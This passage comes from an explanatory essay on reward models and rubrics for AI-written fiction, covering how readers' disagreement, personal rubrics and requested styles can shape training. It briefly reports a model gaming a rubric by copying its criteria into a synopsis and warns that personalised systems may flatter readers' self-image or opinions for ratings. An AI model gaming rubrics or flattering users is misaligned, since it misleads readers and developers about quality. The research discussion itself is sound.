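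The problem also appears in real data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two collections of chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which at least three people judged each pair. Preferences diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs to find the causes, and "aesthetic taste" played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 22% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one example, the request was for a refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky".

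Bradley–Terry models trained on this data favoured one answer about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed. An LLM judge similarly picked a winner for 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than error, because they could find a sensible reason for it in the texts. But annotators can disagree out of carelessness even when two answers differ in style, and the study doesn't show whether the same people would make the same choices again.

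### A mean and a spread

The simplest alternative gives each text two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve of readers' scores. The chance that a reader prefers text A to text B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A large spread pulls this chance towards one half even when the means are far apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained an early version. Zhang and colleagues improved it by using ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences, and by allowing for the fact that people tend to give similar texts similar scores.

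They then tested whether the models could pick out the pairs that strongly divided people. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model had an AUC of 0.458, slightly worse than guessing, and the model with a mean and a spread reached 0.615. On HelpSteer2, the same two kinds of model scored 0.482 and 0.582, and a model that predicts how many people will give each of five marks scored 0.648. Adding a spread didn't make the model worse at predicting individual choices. But an AUC of 0.615 means it ranks a divisive pair above an agreed one only about 62% of the time, which is too weak to rely on for any single story.

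A bell curve also has only one peak, so it suits readers whose opinions vary around a middle. If half of them love a story and half hate it, their scores have two peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit with a technique from image generators. The model starts with random noise and refines it in steps into a score for the text. Running it 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form one cluster or several.

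The clusters were checked against HelpSteer2, where several people had rated each answer from 0 to 4. When people's ratings for helpfulness were within a point of one another, 37.6% of the model's outputs had separate peaks. When some people gave low marks and others high ones, 63.2% did. The trend is in the right direction, but the model still predicts divided ratings for more than a third of the answers on which people nearly agreed. The human clusters are also uncertain, because with only three to five ratings per answer, a gap between high and low marks can easily appear by chance.

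The researchers usually turn the 32 scores into one reward by taking their mean, which again averages away the disagreement. Their main benchmarks cover subjects such as chat, mathematics, code and safety, but not fiction.

### Several rewards that vote

A spread of scores shows that readers disagree about a text, but not which other texts the same readers would like. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an ensemble of reward functions, each with a weight and its own consistent ranking of texts. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two texts, the total weight of the functions that rank the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it.

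If 60% of readers prefer plain prose and 40% prefer ornate prose, two reward functions weighted 0.6 and 0.4 are enough to represent the split. A single function that always favors plain prose treats that preference as unanimous, so its squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed depends on how much error the developer will accept, not on the number of readers. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of functions guaranteed to be enough.

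The researchers train the functions one at a time. They fit the first to the vote shares and each later one to the errors the ensemble still makes, readjusting all the weights after each addition. They tested this on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, summaries of Reddit posts, and a dataset in which reward models stand in for people. In each case, an ensemble of two to four functions had a lower error than any single function that always picks a winner could achieve.

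An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60/40 vote, through the size of the gap between the two responses' scores, so predicting the split is a fairly easy test. The advantage of an ensemble of reward functions is that a developer could train a separate writing model on each function, and each model would then write consistently for one taste. Halpern and colleagues didn't train such models. Instead, they had each function rank 100 responses to the same prompt and found that the rankings differed. They suggest story creation as a use for the ensemble but didn't test it.

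None of these studies reports a separate result for creative writing, although Zhang and colleagues' data includes some creative requests. The nearest thing to a test is *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026), which trained a small model to match how often people gave each answer to questions from the quiz show *Family Feud*. The model matched people better on new quiz questions but got worse at fiction. It stopped partway through about one story in three, told the story of a girl in a village more often than before, and left the punchlines off its jokes.

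The result shows that a model can learn to vary its quiz answers as people do without learning to vary its stories. The stories were probably unfinished because the quiz answers were only a few words long, so the result doesn't show that matching a distribution harms fiction in general. Broader training may work better. The dissertation *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* describes a method that uses more than 40 datasets and improves several forms of pluralism along with instruction-following.

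### What the votes leave open

The example with three stories has a second explanation. Suppose half the readers rank them conventional, ornate, spare, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. Every pair still splits 50/50, but the ornate story is now everyone's second choice, while half the readers rank the conventional one first and half rank it last. Pairwise votes can't distinguish these two populations, however many readers take part. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of tastes can produce the same votes, so they look for any ensemble that fits, and some of its members may have a taste that no actual reader has.

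Asking readers to choose their favourite of all three stories would distinguish the two populations in this example, because nobody in the original population would choose the conventional story and nobody in the alternative population would choose the ornate one.

If each reader judges only once, a 60/40 vote for plain prose doesn't show whether readers disagree or their choices are noisy. Perhaps 60% of readers always prefer plain prose and 40% never do, or perhaps all readers have the same slight preference and each chooses plain prose 60% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about who made each choice, no estimator in a large standard class can reliably measure how much preferences vary between people.

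Asking readers to judge the same pair twice would separate taste from noise, as it would for grades. If readers' tastes are fixed and 60% prefer plain prose, 60% will choose it both times. If every reader instead has a 60% chance of choosing it each time, and the two choices are independent, only 36% will choose it both times (0.6 × 0.6). The excess over 36% measures real differences between readers.

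Some readers may also have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), repeat judgements and an option to abstain recover different parts of the information about the disagreement, and a researcher needs both to recover all of it.

Small panels make disagreement harder to represent. If a population splits 60/40 on a pair, three readers drawn from it will all agree 28% of the time, making the pair look unanimous. *LiteraryTaste* had only three readers per pair, so it is a weak basis for a reward that represents disagreement, although it does record who made each choice.

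Fang and colleagues solve a narrower version of the problem. In the formula with a mean and a spread, doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so votes can't fix the scale. They add two yes-or-no labels for each text, which record whether it clears a low threshold of quality, τ₁, and a high one, τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the shares of readers who say yes. Then

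σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 7 out of 10. If 84% of readers put a story above 4 and 16% put it above 7, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean is 5.5 and the spread is 1.5. If the shares for another story are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 5.5 but the spread is 3. We can therefore tell from the labels that readers disagree more about the second story.

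In the experiments, however, the labels came from reward models and LLM judges, not from readers. With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small reward model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better answer, against 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model. On another benchmark it did slightly worse, 58.2% against 59.3%. The labels also carry the judge's opinion of what a good answer is, which the Bradley–Terry model didn't have. The gain may therefore come from the judge's knowledge, and doesn't show that the predicted spread matches disagreement between people.

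For fiction, labels from a judge would bring the judge's taste back into the reward. Real readers could easily supply the labels instead by answering questions such as "Would you finish this?" and "Would you recommend it?" Their answers would set the scale but wouldn't separate lasting tastes from passing moods.

### Choosing what to write for divided readers

Even a perfect record of readers' tastes doesn't determine what the model should write. Suppose 60% of readers really do want plain prose, 40% want ornate prose, and each is satisfied only by the style they prefer. A developer could follow any of these rules:

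| Rule | What the model writes | Plain readers satisfied | Ornate readers satisfied | All readers satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Plain every time | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Proportional | Plain 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Best for the worst-off group | Plain half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Several drafts | One of each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Of the three rules that produce a single draft, always writing plain prose satisfies the most readers. Ordinary training comes close to that rule when it turns a 60/40 split into 98% plain stories. The case for the proportional rule is stronger over many requests, because a reader who likes ornate prose and asks for ten stories gets about four in that style instead of none.

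The three rules that produce a single draft are settings of one formula. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of welfare functions, which combine people's satisfaction into one number:

w = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here u can be each reader's chance of getting the style they like, and α sets how much extra weight goes to the readers who are served worst. At α = 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean. For the 60/40 readers, w is highest when the ratio of plain to ornate stories is 1.5^(1/α). At α = 0 the model should write only plain prose, at α = 1 it should match the readers' proportions, and as α grows the best mix approaches half and half. Choosing α is a judgment about fairness, so a survey of literary taste can't settle it.

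Rules that protect the worst-off readers can leave every group worse off if a developer applies them to one story at a time. Suppose one group of readers prefers plain prose and another prefers ornate prose. Each gives 9 to a story in its preferred style, 3 to one in the other style and 5 to a conventional story. The rule favors the conventional story because its lowest mark is 5, while the lowest mark for each of the others is 3. But a model that alternates between plain and ornate prose would get an average of 6 from each group, compared with 5 for a model that writes only conventional stories. The usual training loop scores each story separately, so under this rule it would reward the conventional one.

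Subtracting a penalty for disagreement has a similar effect. When Siththaranjan and colleagues scored chatbot answers near the bottom of their predicted range, one reward model gave harmful answers the higher score 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1%. That makes sense for safety, where disagreement can signal that an answer is helpful but dangerous. In the fiction example, the plain story has a mean of 6.6 and a standard deviation of 2.9. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 3.7, below the conventional story's 5, so the penalty would train the model away from stories that most readers love.

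If the model offers one draft in each style, readers can choose for themselves and the model doesn't have to favor one group. This works best for short pieces. With a novel, the model could offer several opening pages and continue the one the reader picks. But the number of drafts grows quickly as readers disagree about more things. If they also divide over happy or sad endings and over first- or third-person narration, covering every combination takes eight drafts. And sometimes no reader can choose, as when a studio wants a single script.

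### Whose 60%?

The highest-average and proportional rules depend on the 60/40 figure, which depends on which readers are counted. The other two rules don't use the figure, but a developer who follows them still has to decide which groups of readers to include. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a general chatbot, but don't settle the question. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) treat the choice of population as separate from the decision about what a model should do about disagreement. Of the 70 works they collected, only 29 specified both a pluralistic aim and a measured human population clearly enough to enter their main comparison.

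Even with a fixed set of readers, a developer has to decide whether to count people or requests. Suppose 60 of 100 readers like plain prose and each ask for one story a week, while the other 40 like ornate prose and each ask for three. Most readers want plain prose, but two-thirds of the requests come from those who want ornate prose. A company that trains on its usage logs would therefore have data that mostly favors ornate prose, while one that surveys its customers would have data that mostly favors plain prose.

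A model can also match readers' overall preferences while making large errors within each group. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example that can be adapted to fiction. Suppose half the readers mainly read romance and half mainly read literary fiction, and that 80% of the romance readers and 20% of the literary readers want a happy ending. A model could give happy endings to 20% of the romance readers and 80% of the literary readers. Half of its stories would end happily, matching readers' overall preference, but its share of happy endings would be off by 60 percentage points in each group.

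Checking smaller groups would expose that error, but each group would have fewer readers, making the estimates less certain. A developer also has to guess which divisions matter. Age and nationality are easy to record, but they may have little to do with whether someone likes ornate prose.

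## Would a separate rubric for each reader work better?

A developer who fits a separate rubric to each reader doesn't have to guess which groups of readers matter or decide whose taste to favor. The developer can either keep the same criteria for everyone and fit the weights to each reader, or have a language model write new criteria based on what each reader has liked before.

### Fitting the weights

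With separate rubrics, the two editors can keep their opposite weights on imagery and economy. The ornate story about the late mother's house scores higher on the first editor's rubric and the spare one scores higher on the second's, so neither editor has to accept the tie that came from averaging.

Most readers can't state their weights, but a developer can estimate them from choices. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, do this with a version of the Bradley–Terry model. For each pair of stories, they take the difference in marks on every criterion and divide by the largest difference. Leaving out a preliminary rescaling of the marks, the ornate story differs from the spare one by +1 on imagery, −1 on economy and 0 on plot. The chance that a reader picks the ornate story is then

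1 / (1 + exp(−(w_imagery − w_economy) / τ))

where τ is larger for readers whose choices are more erratic. If τ is 0.1, the first editor picks the ornate story 95% of the time and the second 5%. If τ is 0.5, the figures are 65% and 35%.

The developer can't learn how much plot matters to a reader from choices between these two stories, because both have the same mark for plot. A reader with weights of 0.35 for imagery, 0.05 for economy and 0.6 for plot would choose exactly as the first editor does. The developer therefore needs pairs that differ in many ways, not just a lot of pairs.

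Shen and colleagues trained 16 copies of a small model, each to do well on one criterion, such as imagery, dialogue or avoiding purple prose. To write for a particular reader, they average the copies' parameters using that reader's weights, so adding a reader requires no further training. They tested the result on seven simulated readers, each a language model instructed to judge as a particular person would. The table shows how often these readers preferred the fitted model's stories to those of four alternatives, leaving out undecided comparisons.

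| Alternative | After 100 choices | After 500 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for everyone | 64.3% | 76.1% |
| Personal reward model that picks the best of eight drafts | 56.8% | 67.1% |
| Written principles, inferred from the reader's choices | 44.0% | 52.6% |
| Separate training for each reader | 36.1% | 49.0% |

Fitted weights did clearly better than equal ones, but after 100 choices they did worse than written principles and separate training. The comparison with written principles may be unfair, because each simulated reader is a written description. Another language model could plausibly recover that description from the simulated reader's choices, but a real reader's taste may not fit in a paragraph.

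A rival method that allows negative weights beat Shen and colleagues' method about two to one. The rival method also combines the copies differently, so negative weights may not explain the whole gap. Still, it makes sense that they would help, because some readers dislike dialogue or lush description, and a rubric whose lowest weight is zero can't be used to lower a story's score for those qualities.

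### Writing new criteria

Ueda and Takayanagi (2025), in *PREFINE*, take the other approach and write a new rubric for each reader. Their system doesn't train the writing model. It revises each story as follows:

1. A language model writes a first draft without any information about the reader.
2. The same model, told to act as a psychologist, reads the person's past judgements and writes observations about their personality and motives.
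3. These observations become the instructions for a simulated reader, which writes three to five criteria.
4. The simulated reader scores the draft on each criterion and suggests changes.
5. The model revises the draft, and steps 4 and 5 repeat for up to seven rounds.

The criteria in one rubric are high-stakes situations, characters who challenge authority, innovative storytelling, complex moral issues and a strong sense of self-determination. The draft is a synopsis about two school friends in a small Southern town in 1951. After one round of revision, the town's textile mill is about to close and one of the boys writes for an underground newspaper. These changes add conflict, but the synopsis now also includes claims that it unfolds "in a non-linear narrative" and that the characters' "autonomy and self-determination" guide their decisions. The model met the rubric partly by copying its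 words into the story, much as the gladiator story in *RISE-RL* came with a note listing its merits.

Ueda and Takayanagi first tested the system with model judges. On one dataset, where the system had only one past choice from each person, its plots won 67% of comparisons with plots from a prompt containing that choice, and 83% with plots revised using a fixed rubric. But the judge matched real people's choices only 63.3% of the time. The written personal rubric made no visible difference on a second dataset, of film synopses, where the full system averaged 7.49 out of 10 and two versions without the rubric averaged 7.49 and 7.53.

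Fourteen graduate students each rated and commented on four film synopses, which served as their history, and then judged synopses written for them. They gave the full system's synopses an average of 7.82 out of 10, compared with 6.70 for revision with a fixed rubric and 5.39 for a prompt containing their history. Revision with the fixed rubric used no information about the students but still scored higher than the prompt, so repeated revision probably accounts for much of the improvement.

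The remaining gap of 1.12 points may come from personalisation, but the study didn't include synopses revised with another student's rubric, which would be needed to tell. Students who thought their rubric suited them gave higher marks to the full system, but not to the other two methods. However, they saw the rubric after rating the synopses, so those who had enjoyed the synopses may have judged the rubric more kindly.

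### Learning a rubric from someone's own writing

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, train a model to write better personal rubrics. It reads up to ten texts by one person and proposes criteria, and the system discards any criterion that one of those texts fails. The remaining criteria then score a further text by the same person and several AI imitations of it. The model earns more reward the further the real text scores above the imitations:

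Γ = product over imitations of 1 / (1 + exp(−20 × (S_real − S_imitation)))

S is a text's average score on the criteria, from 0 to 1. If the real text scores 0.9 and an imitation scores 0.8, that imitation contributes a factor of 0.88. With five such imitations, Γ is about 0.53. If the real text and all five imitations score the same, Γ falls to 0.03, so a rubric that any competent text would satisfy gets almost no reward. When the researchers rewarded only a high score for the real text, the model wrote criteria that nearly every text passed.

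The data came from Amazon reviews of books and films, Reddit posts and news headlines. The main measure is the share of people whose real text meets every criterion, minus the share for whom text from the best imitation method does. For one version of the trained model, the difference was 2.6 percentage points on reviews, 7.8 on Reddit posts and 1.8 on headlines. For rubrics from a much larger untrained model, it was 0.7, 0.4 and −2.2. The trained model also produced a usable rubric for about 99% of people, compared with 49% to 75% before training.

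These gains are small, and they depend on having enough history, as the results for Amazon reviews show.

| Past reviews available | Lead of the real review, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.8 |
| 2 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.6 |

Without a person's history, the rubric is generic, and the best imitations pass it more often than the real reviews do. Personal history therefore helps identify how someone writes, but not what they like to read. A person who writes blunt three-line reviews may love ornate novels. None of the three datasets contains fiction, and Qiu and colleagues didn't use the rubrics to train a writing model.

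### Tests on fiction with real readers

*StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with readers' taste. It collected public Goodreads reviews by 780 people and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn them into profiles covering plot, characters, language, worldview and theme. A model then rewrote chapters of novels to suit each profile.

In a pilot study, ten people compared versions of passages from eight books. Average satisfaction was 3.43 for the originals, 3.51 for rewrites that changed only the style, and 4.27 for rewrites that also added scene detail, emotion and interaction between characters. This suggests that adjusting the prose alone does little for a reader, so a rubric that only reweights imagery and economy might not help much. But the readers may have preferred fuller scenes whether or not they matched their taste. The pilot didn't test this, because it had no equally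 rich version written for someone else's taste. The main tests relied on automatic scores and five newly generated profiles, so they don't show whether any of the Goodreads reviewers would like the results.

There is better evidence for fitting a story to a reader's life than to their taste. In *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026), 31 older adults each read four short health stories. Without jokes, the personalised version scored 6.65 out of 7 for relevance and the fixed version 5.77. With jokes, the gap was smaller, with scores of 6.26 and 5.97. These results may not apply to novels, because a health story works partly by resembling the reader's situation, while many people read novels to meet characters unlike themselves.

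A convincing test for fiction would give each reader three unlabelled stories: one written to their own rubric, one to another reader's, and one to a shared rubric. If readers prefer the story written to their own rubric over the one written to another reader's, personalisation works. If they like those two equally and prefer both to the shared-rubric story, the benefit comes from having a more specific rubric, regardless of whose taste it describes.

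### Personal rubrics and personal reward models

A developer could also skip written criteria and train a reward model on each reader's choices, as Chung and colleagues did in *LiteraryTaste* with 90 choices per reader. A written rubric can start from much less data, such as the four rated synopses Ueda and Takayanagi used, but a rubric based on so little evidence may be mostly guesswork.

No study here tests both fitted rubric weights and a personal reward model on the same real readers, so it is unclear which is more accurate for fiction. Fitted weights beat the reward model on Shen and colleagues' simulated readers. A reward model could do better with real readers, since it can learn preferences that nobody has put into words. That advantage would probably appear only after a reader had made many choices, and few readers will complete hundreds of comparisons.

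A rubric's clearest advantage is that the reader can correct it. Someone who finds "willing to challenge authority" in their rubric can delete it, and Ueda and Takayanagi plan to let people choose or adjust their criteria. Cui and colleagues' reward model scores a story against a written profile, so a reader could edit the profile but couldn't see how the model applies it.

A reader's corrections can also make a rubric worse. People's stated tastes predicted their choices poorly in *LiteraryTaste*, so a reader may delete an accurate criterion because it is unflattering. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) raises the concern that people who help design an AI system to represent their preferences may trust it too much. A developer could check an edit by showing the reader a few pairs of stories that the old and new rubrics rank differently.

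### New readers, privacy and stereotypes

A new reader has no history to learn from, so developers usually start with a shared rubric and adjust it gradually as the reader makes choices. Suppose the shared weight on imagery is 0.35, a reader's choices imply a weight of 0.5, and the developer counts the shared weight as equivalent to 20 choices. After five choices the reader's weight is (20 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.5) / 25 = 0.38, and after 100 choices it is 0.475.

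Shen and colleagues' method also starts from equal weights. Their simulated readers preferred the fitted model after only ten choices, but after 25 the range of plausible weights was still about as wide as at the start. Most readers' weights would therefore stay near the shared starting point for a long time, and the developer still has to decide whose taste that starting point reflects.

Privacy is harder to address, because what people read can reveal their politics, religion, health or sexuality. Cui and colleagues removed identifying details and say that nobody should use their system to infer sensitive traits. But PREFINE's second step deliberately infers a reader's emotional tendencies and motives from their taste. The system could improve a story without doing this, by writing criteria about stories directly from the reader's choices. It could then keep only those criteria and delete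 the history, since five lines about pacing and dialogue would reveal much less than a list of every book someone has read.

Simulated readers also tend to reflect people in general rather than a particular person. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), which concerns design rather than fiction, detailed descriptions of real people produced nearly the same preferences as descriptions with no features. Many of the model's reasons resembled impersonal guidelines. PREFINE's sample rubric is similarly generic, since few readers would object to complex moral issues or multi-dimensional characters. Using a person's actual choices instead of their age or nationality reduces the risk of stereotyping, but with only one choice to go on, the model has to fill in almost everything else from general assumptions about people.

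### When reading changes taste

The most serious objection to personal rubrics is that people's tastes change, partly because of what they read. In Hume's example, a reader loves Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty. A rubric fitted to that reader at twenty would keep rewarding writing like Ovid's, and the reader might never read the books that would have led to Tacitus.

A reading history doesn't show whether someone dislikes a kind of writing or has never tried it. If every novel a person has read has a strong plot, "has a strong plot" will pass any check against that history, including the strict one that Qiu and colleagues use. Reading and loving one novel without a plot would remove the criterion, but a model that follows the rubric won't write one.

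Confining a reader to one kind of story can also prevent the rubric from being corrected. Suppose the first editor's model now writes only ornate stories, all scoring 9 for imagery and 4 for economy. The editor's choices between them will depend on plot and chance. Even if the editor has come to prefer spare prose, those choices won't reveal it, and the estimated weights will stay the same. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats taste as fixed. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) is one attempt to address this, but a system that tracks taste can follow a change only if something other than the system has caused it.

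One remedy is to write some stories outside the rubric. If a reader gives 9 to stories in the usual style and 3 to unfamiliar ones, making one story in five unfamiliar lowers the average from 9 to 7.8. A reward based on immediate ratings will therefore penalize the change, even if one of the unfamiliar stories becomes the reader's favourite a year later. The developer has to set the share of unfamiliar stories independently of the reward, or ask readers to rate the stories again later.

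Defenders of personalisation can reply that nobody appointed the developer to improve people's taste, and that a tired reader who wants another cosy mystery is entitled to one. Readers can also find unfamiliar books elsewhere, and a single shared rubric confines everyone to the same taste, which is arguably worse than confining each reader to their own. These are good reasons to let readers set the share of unfamiliar stories themselves, even to zero, but they don't justify making zero the default, because a reader can't ask for a kind of story they don't know exists.

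Flattery is a related danger. A system that infers that a reader is independent-minded may earn high ratings by writing heroes who defy authority, which indirectly praises the reader, and it could flatter political opinions in the same way. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) reports that personalised AI increased superficial engagement in reading, which is a reason not to treat engagement as proof of a good story. A developer could limit personal criteria to features such as pace, structure and prose, and exclude the reader's character and beliefs. This would make the most direct flattery harder to reward, though it wouldn't remove all of it.

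### Rubrics for groups of readers

A middle course is to write a few rubrics for different types of reader and choose which one applies to each person based on their choices. Marco and colleagues argue from their two clusters that a universal standard of good writing seems to be an oversimplification. Group rubrics may also suit simulated readers better than individual ones. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models reproduced the overall pattern of a population's answers more reliably than individual answers.

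Very few choices can be enough to place a reader in a group. Suppose two types of reader are equally common, and one picks the ornate story in 80% of pairs while the other picks it in 20%. Assigning readers by the majority of three choices puts about 90% of them in the right group. But if the types pick the ornate story 60% and 40% of the time, three choices put only about 65% in the right group, and reaching 90% takes about 40 choices. Agreement among readers in *LiteraryTaste* was low enough that real groups may well overlap this much.

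Groups also reduce some of the other problems. The developer needs to store only which rubric a reader uses, and a bored reader can switch to another or ask for a particular style. Readers would see from the available rubrics that other tastes exist, which they couldn't from a rubric built only from their own past. But the groups have to reflect what readers like, and Marco and colleagues' clusters reflect only which features matter to a reader, so the two editors could get the same rubric.

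## Is it enough to follow the style the user asks for?

Readers who know what style they want can ask for it, so the simplest answer is that a rubric should encode the taste the user states in the request. This requires no reading history and no guess about which group the user belongs to, and the same person can ask for spare prose one day and ornate prose the next. Researchers in pluralistic alignment would call a model that can follow these requests steerable.

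### Scoring the fit

A rubric can reflect the user's taste by combining a few criteria that suit almost any story, such as a coherent plot, with criteria taken from the request. If someone asks for the story about the late mother's house in plain prose, plot and economy each get half the weight and imagery gets none, so the spare story scores 8 and the ornate one 5.5. If the request is for lush description, imagery replaces economy and the scores swap. Training compares each story only with others written for the same request, so over thousands of requests a model can learn to write in both styles.

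If the request doesn't mention style, only plot counts. Both stories score 7, and training pushes the model towards neither.

Scoring fit on a sliding scale is risky. If plainer prose always scores higher, the model may answer a request for plain prose with a string of four-word sentences. A pass mark would avoid this, because extra plainness would earn nothing once a story was plain enough.

Writer-R1, which builds a new rubric for each request, comes fairly close to this design. Zhao and colleagues tell the model that writes the rubrics to match the topic, genre, audience and tone, and to make at least half the criteria specific to the request. They say that each criterion's description separates required properties from optional style, but they never ask the model to do this in the instructions they print. They ask it to look for implicit requirements as well as stated ones, so a request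 that doesn't mention style can still produce a rubric that favours a particular style. They also ask for levels that increase in "coverage, depth, and satisfaction of constraints", which could easily favour fuller description.

The criteria's weights are partly an accident of how many levels each one has. Each criterion has five to eight levels worth two points each, and the reward is the points earned divided by the maximum. A criterion with eight levels therefore counts 1.6 times as much as one with five.

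Zhao and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, in several ways to see what their method adds. They tested each version on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests, with another model grading the responses.

| Training | All writing | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Imitating sample texts, no rubric | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Imitation, with rubrics written in one step | 0.719 | 0.65 |
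| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| Imitation, with rubrics built in three steps | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.84 |

Writing the rubric in three steps (proposing criteria, merging them, then describing the levels) worked better than writing it in one. The fully trained model also scored higher for meeting style requirements (0.88, up from 0.75). Four experts who didn't know which model had written each text gave the fully trained model 0.708 and the untrained model 0.546, though they applied the benchmark's criteria instead of their own.

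Some of the gain may come from better instructions, because the trained model receives a rubric before it writes and the untrained one doesn't. No version of the experiment removes the supposed separation between required and optional style, so it is unclear whether that separation has any effect. The judge also applies its own standard, since it decides what counts as meeting each level.

### Letting people write the rubric

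Writer-R1's users type only a request, and the system passes the rubric straight to the writing model. A user who doesn't want vivid imagery can't remove it from the rubric. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives users this control. They choose the criteria, set their weights and describe three to six levels for each, with optional suggestions from GPT-4.1. The tool then scores the rubric on whether the criteria suit the task, the levels are distinct and the wording is descriptive. When users apply the rubric to a draft, they can click on a score to see the reasons for it, why it isn't higher and which edits would raise it.

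The researchers tested the two halves of the tool separately. In the first experiment, 48 people revised argumentative essays by learners of English, and a language model scored the essays out of 100 before and after. The essays improved by an average of 30.8 points with iRULER, 23.8 with the same rubric but no explanations, and 16.2 with only a general comment. The difference between the first two groups didn't pass the researchers' strict test of significance, although a second automated score, which didn't use the rubric, did separate them. In the second experiment, 36 people wrote rubrics for advertising copy and public speaking. Rubrics written with iRULER scored 86.3 for quality, and those from the other two groups scored 79.7 and 78.4.

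The scores for the essays seem trustworthy, since two English tutors who marked half of them largely agreed with the model. But neither experiment shows that people end up with writing they like better. The essay writers used a rubric that someone else had written, and the people who wrote rubrics never applied them. Only six people did both, without a comparison group. People also didn't report a significantly greater sense of control with iRULER in either experiment, which is disappointing for a tool meant to give them control.

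A first request is rarely final, as the six people who did both show: they revised their rubrics about twice on average after seeing them applied. One noticed that a criterion for organisation was also leading the model to correct grammar, and decided to narrow it. Another said that thinking about the rubric and the essay together felt "like my brain was splitting in two". Few people will do this much work for one short story, and those who accept GPT-4.1's suggested criteria to save effort may get its taste instead of their own.

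### Naming an author

A quicker way to specify a style is to name a writer who has it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how well this works for 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. Three AI models from 2024 and writers trained in Master of Fine Arts programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in each author's style. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on that author's complete works.

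The judges were 28 expert readers and 516 college-educated general readers. The experts had also written the human passages, but never judged their own. The judges compared an AI passage with a human one without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage.

| | Experts, closer to the author's style | Experts, better written | General readers, closer to the author's style | General readers, better written |
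|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The published results are mostly odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they are. The experts' preference for the fine-tuned model's style has a ratio of 8.16, which corresponds to choosing the AI passage 74% of the time, or less than three to one. The ratio is larger because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. The percentages for the prompted models are approximate because they were converted the same way from the published ratios.

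Expert readers did not find the style they were looking for when the models were only prompted, while general readers saw no difference between the AI and human imitations. Both groups favored the passages from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning also removed most traces of the models' usual style. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. A model prompted to write in a particular style can therefore still show its default style. Newer models may imitate authors better from a prompt.

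A developer who scores how well writing fits a requested style still has to decide whose sense of that style to use, because readers disagreed about fit too. Agreement (kappa) on closeness to the author was between 0.54 and 0.58 among the experts, and between 0.10 and 0.26 among the general readers, some of whom may not have known the author's work well.

The fine-tuned model beat other writers' imitations, not the authors' own writing. Mirowski and colleagues add that many writers find imitation a contrived task because they are trying to develop their own voice. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports interviews with writers who had discovered that they preferred AI passages. Many responded that the value of writing lies in its process and intention. Following a requested style cannot satisfy a reader who wants a story because a person meant it.

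The copyright dispute limits how well a company can meet requests for a particular style. Copyright law doesn't protect style, so a user can generally ask for prose in a living author's manner. But authors have sued over the use of their books in training, and a company that loses may not be free to build the fine-tuned models that imitate those authors best.

### When nobody names a style

Many requests give only a subject. A rubric that relies on the user's stated style then provides no guidance, so the model keeps its earlier habits.

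AI companies acknowledge that they have to choose defaults. In the April version of its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI concedes that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts". In the October version, it says that users and developers can override its guideline-level defaults. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the full order of authority, in which developers' instructions outrank users' instructions, which in turn outrank guidelines. A model may therefore not follow a user's request for a quiet story if it conflicts with the app developer's instructions.

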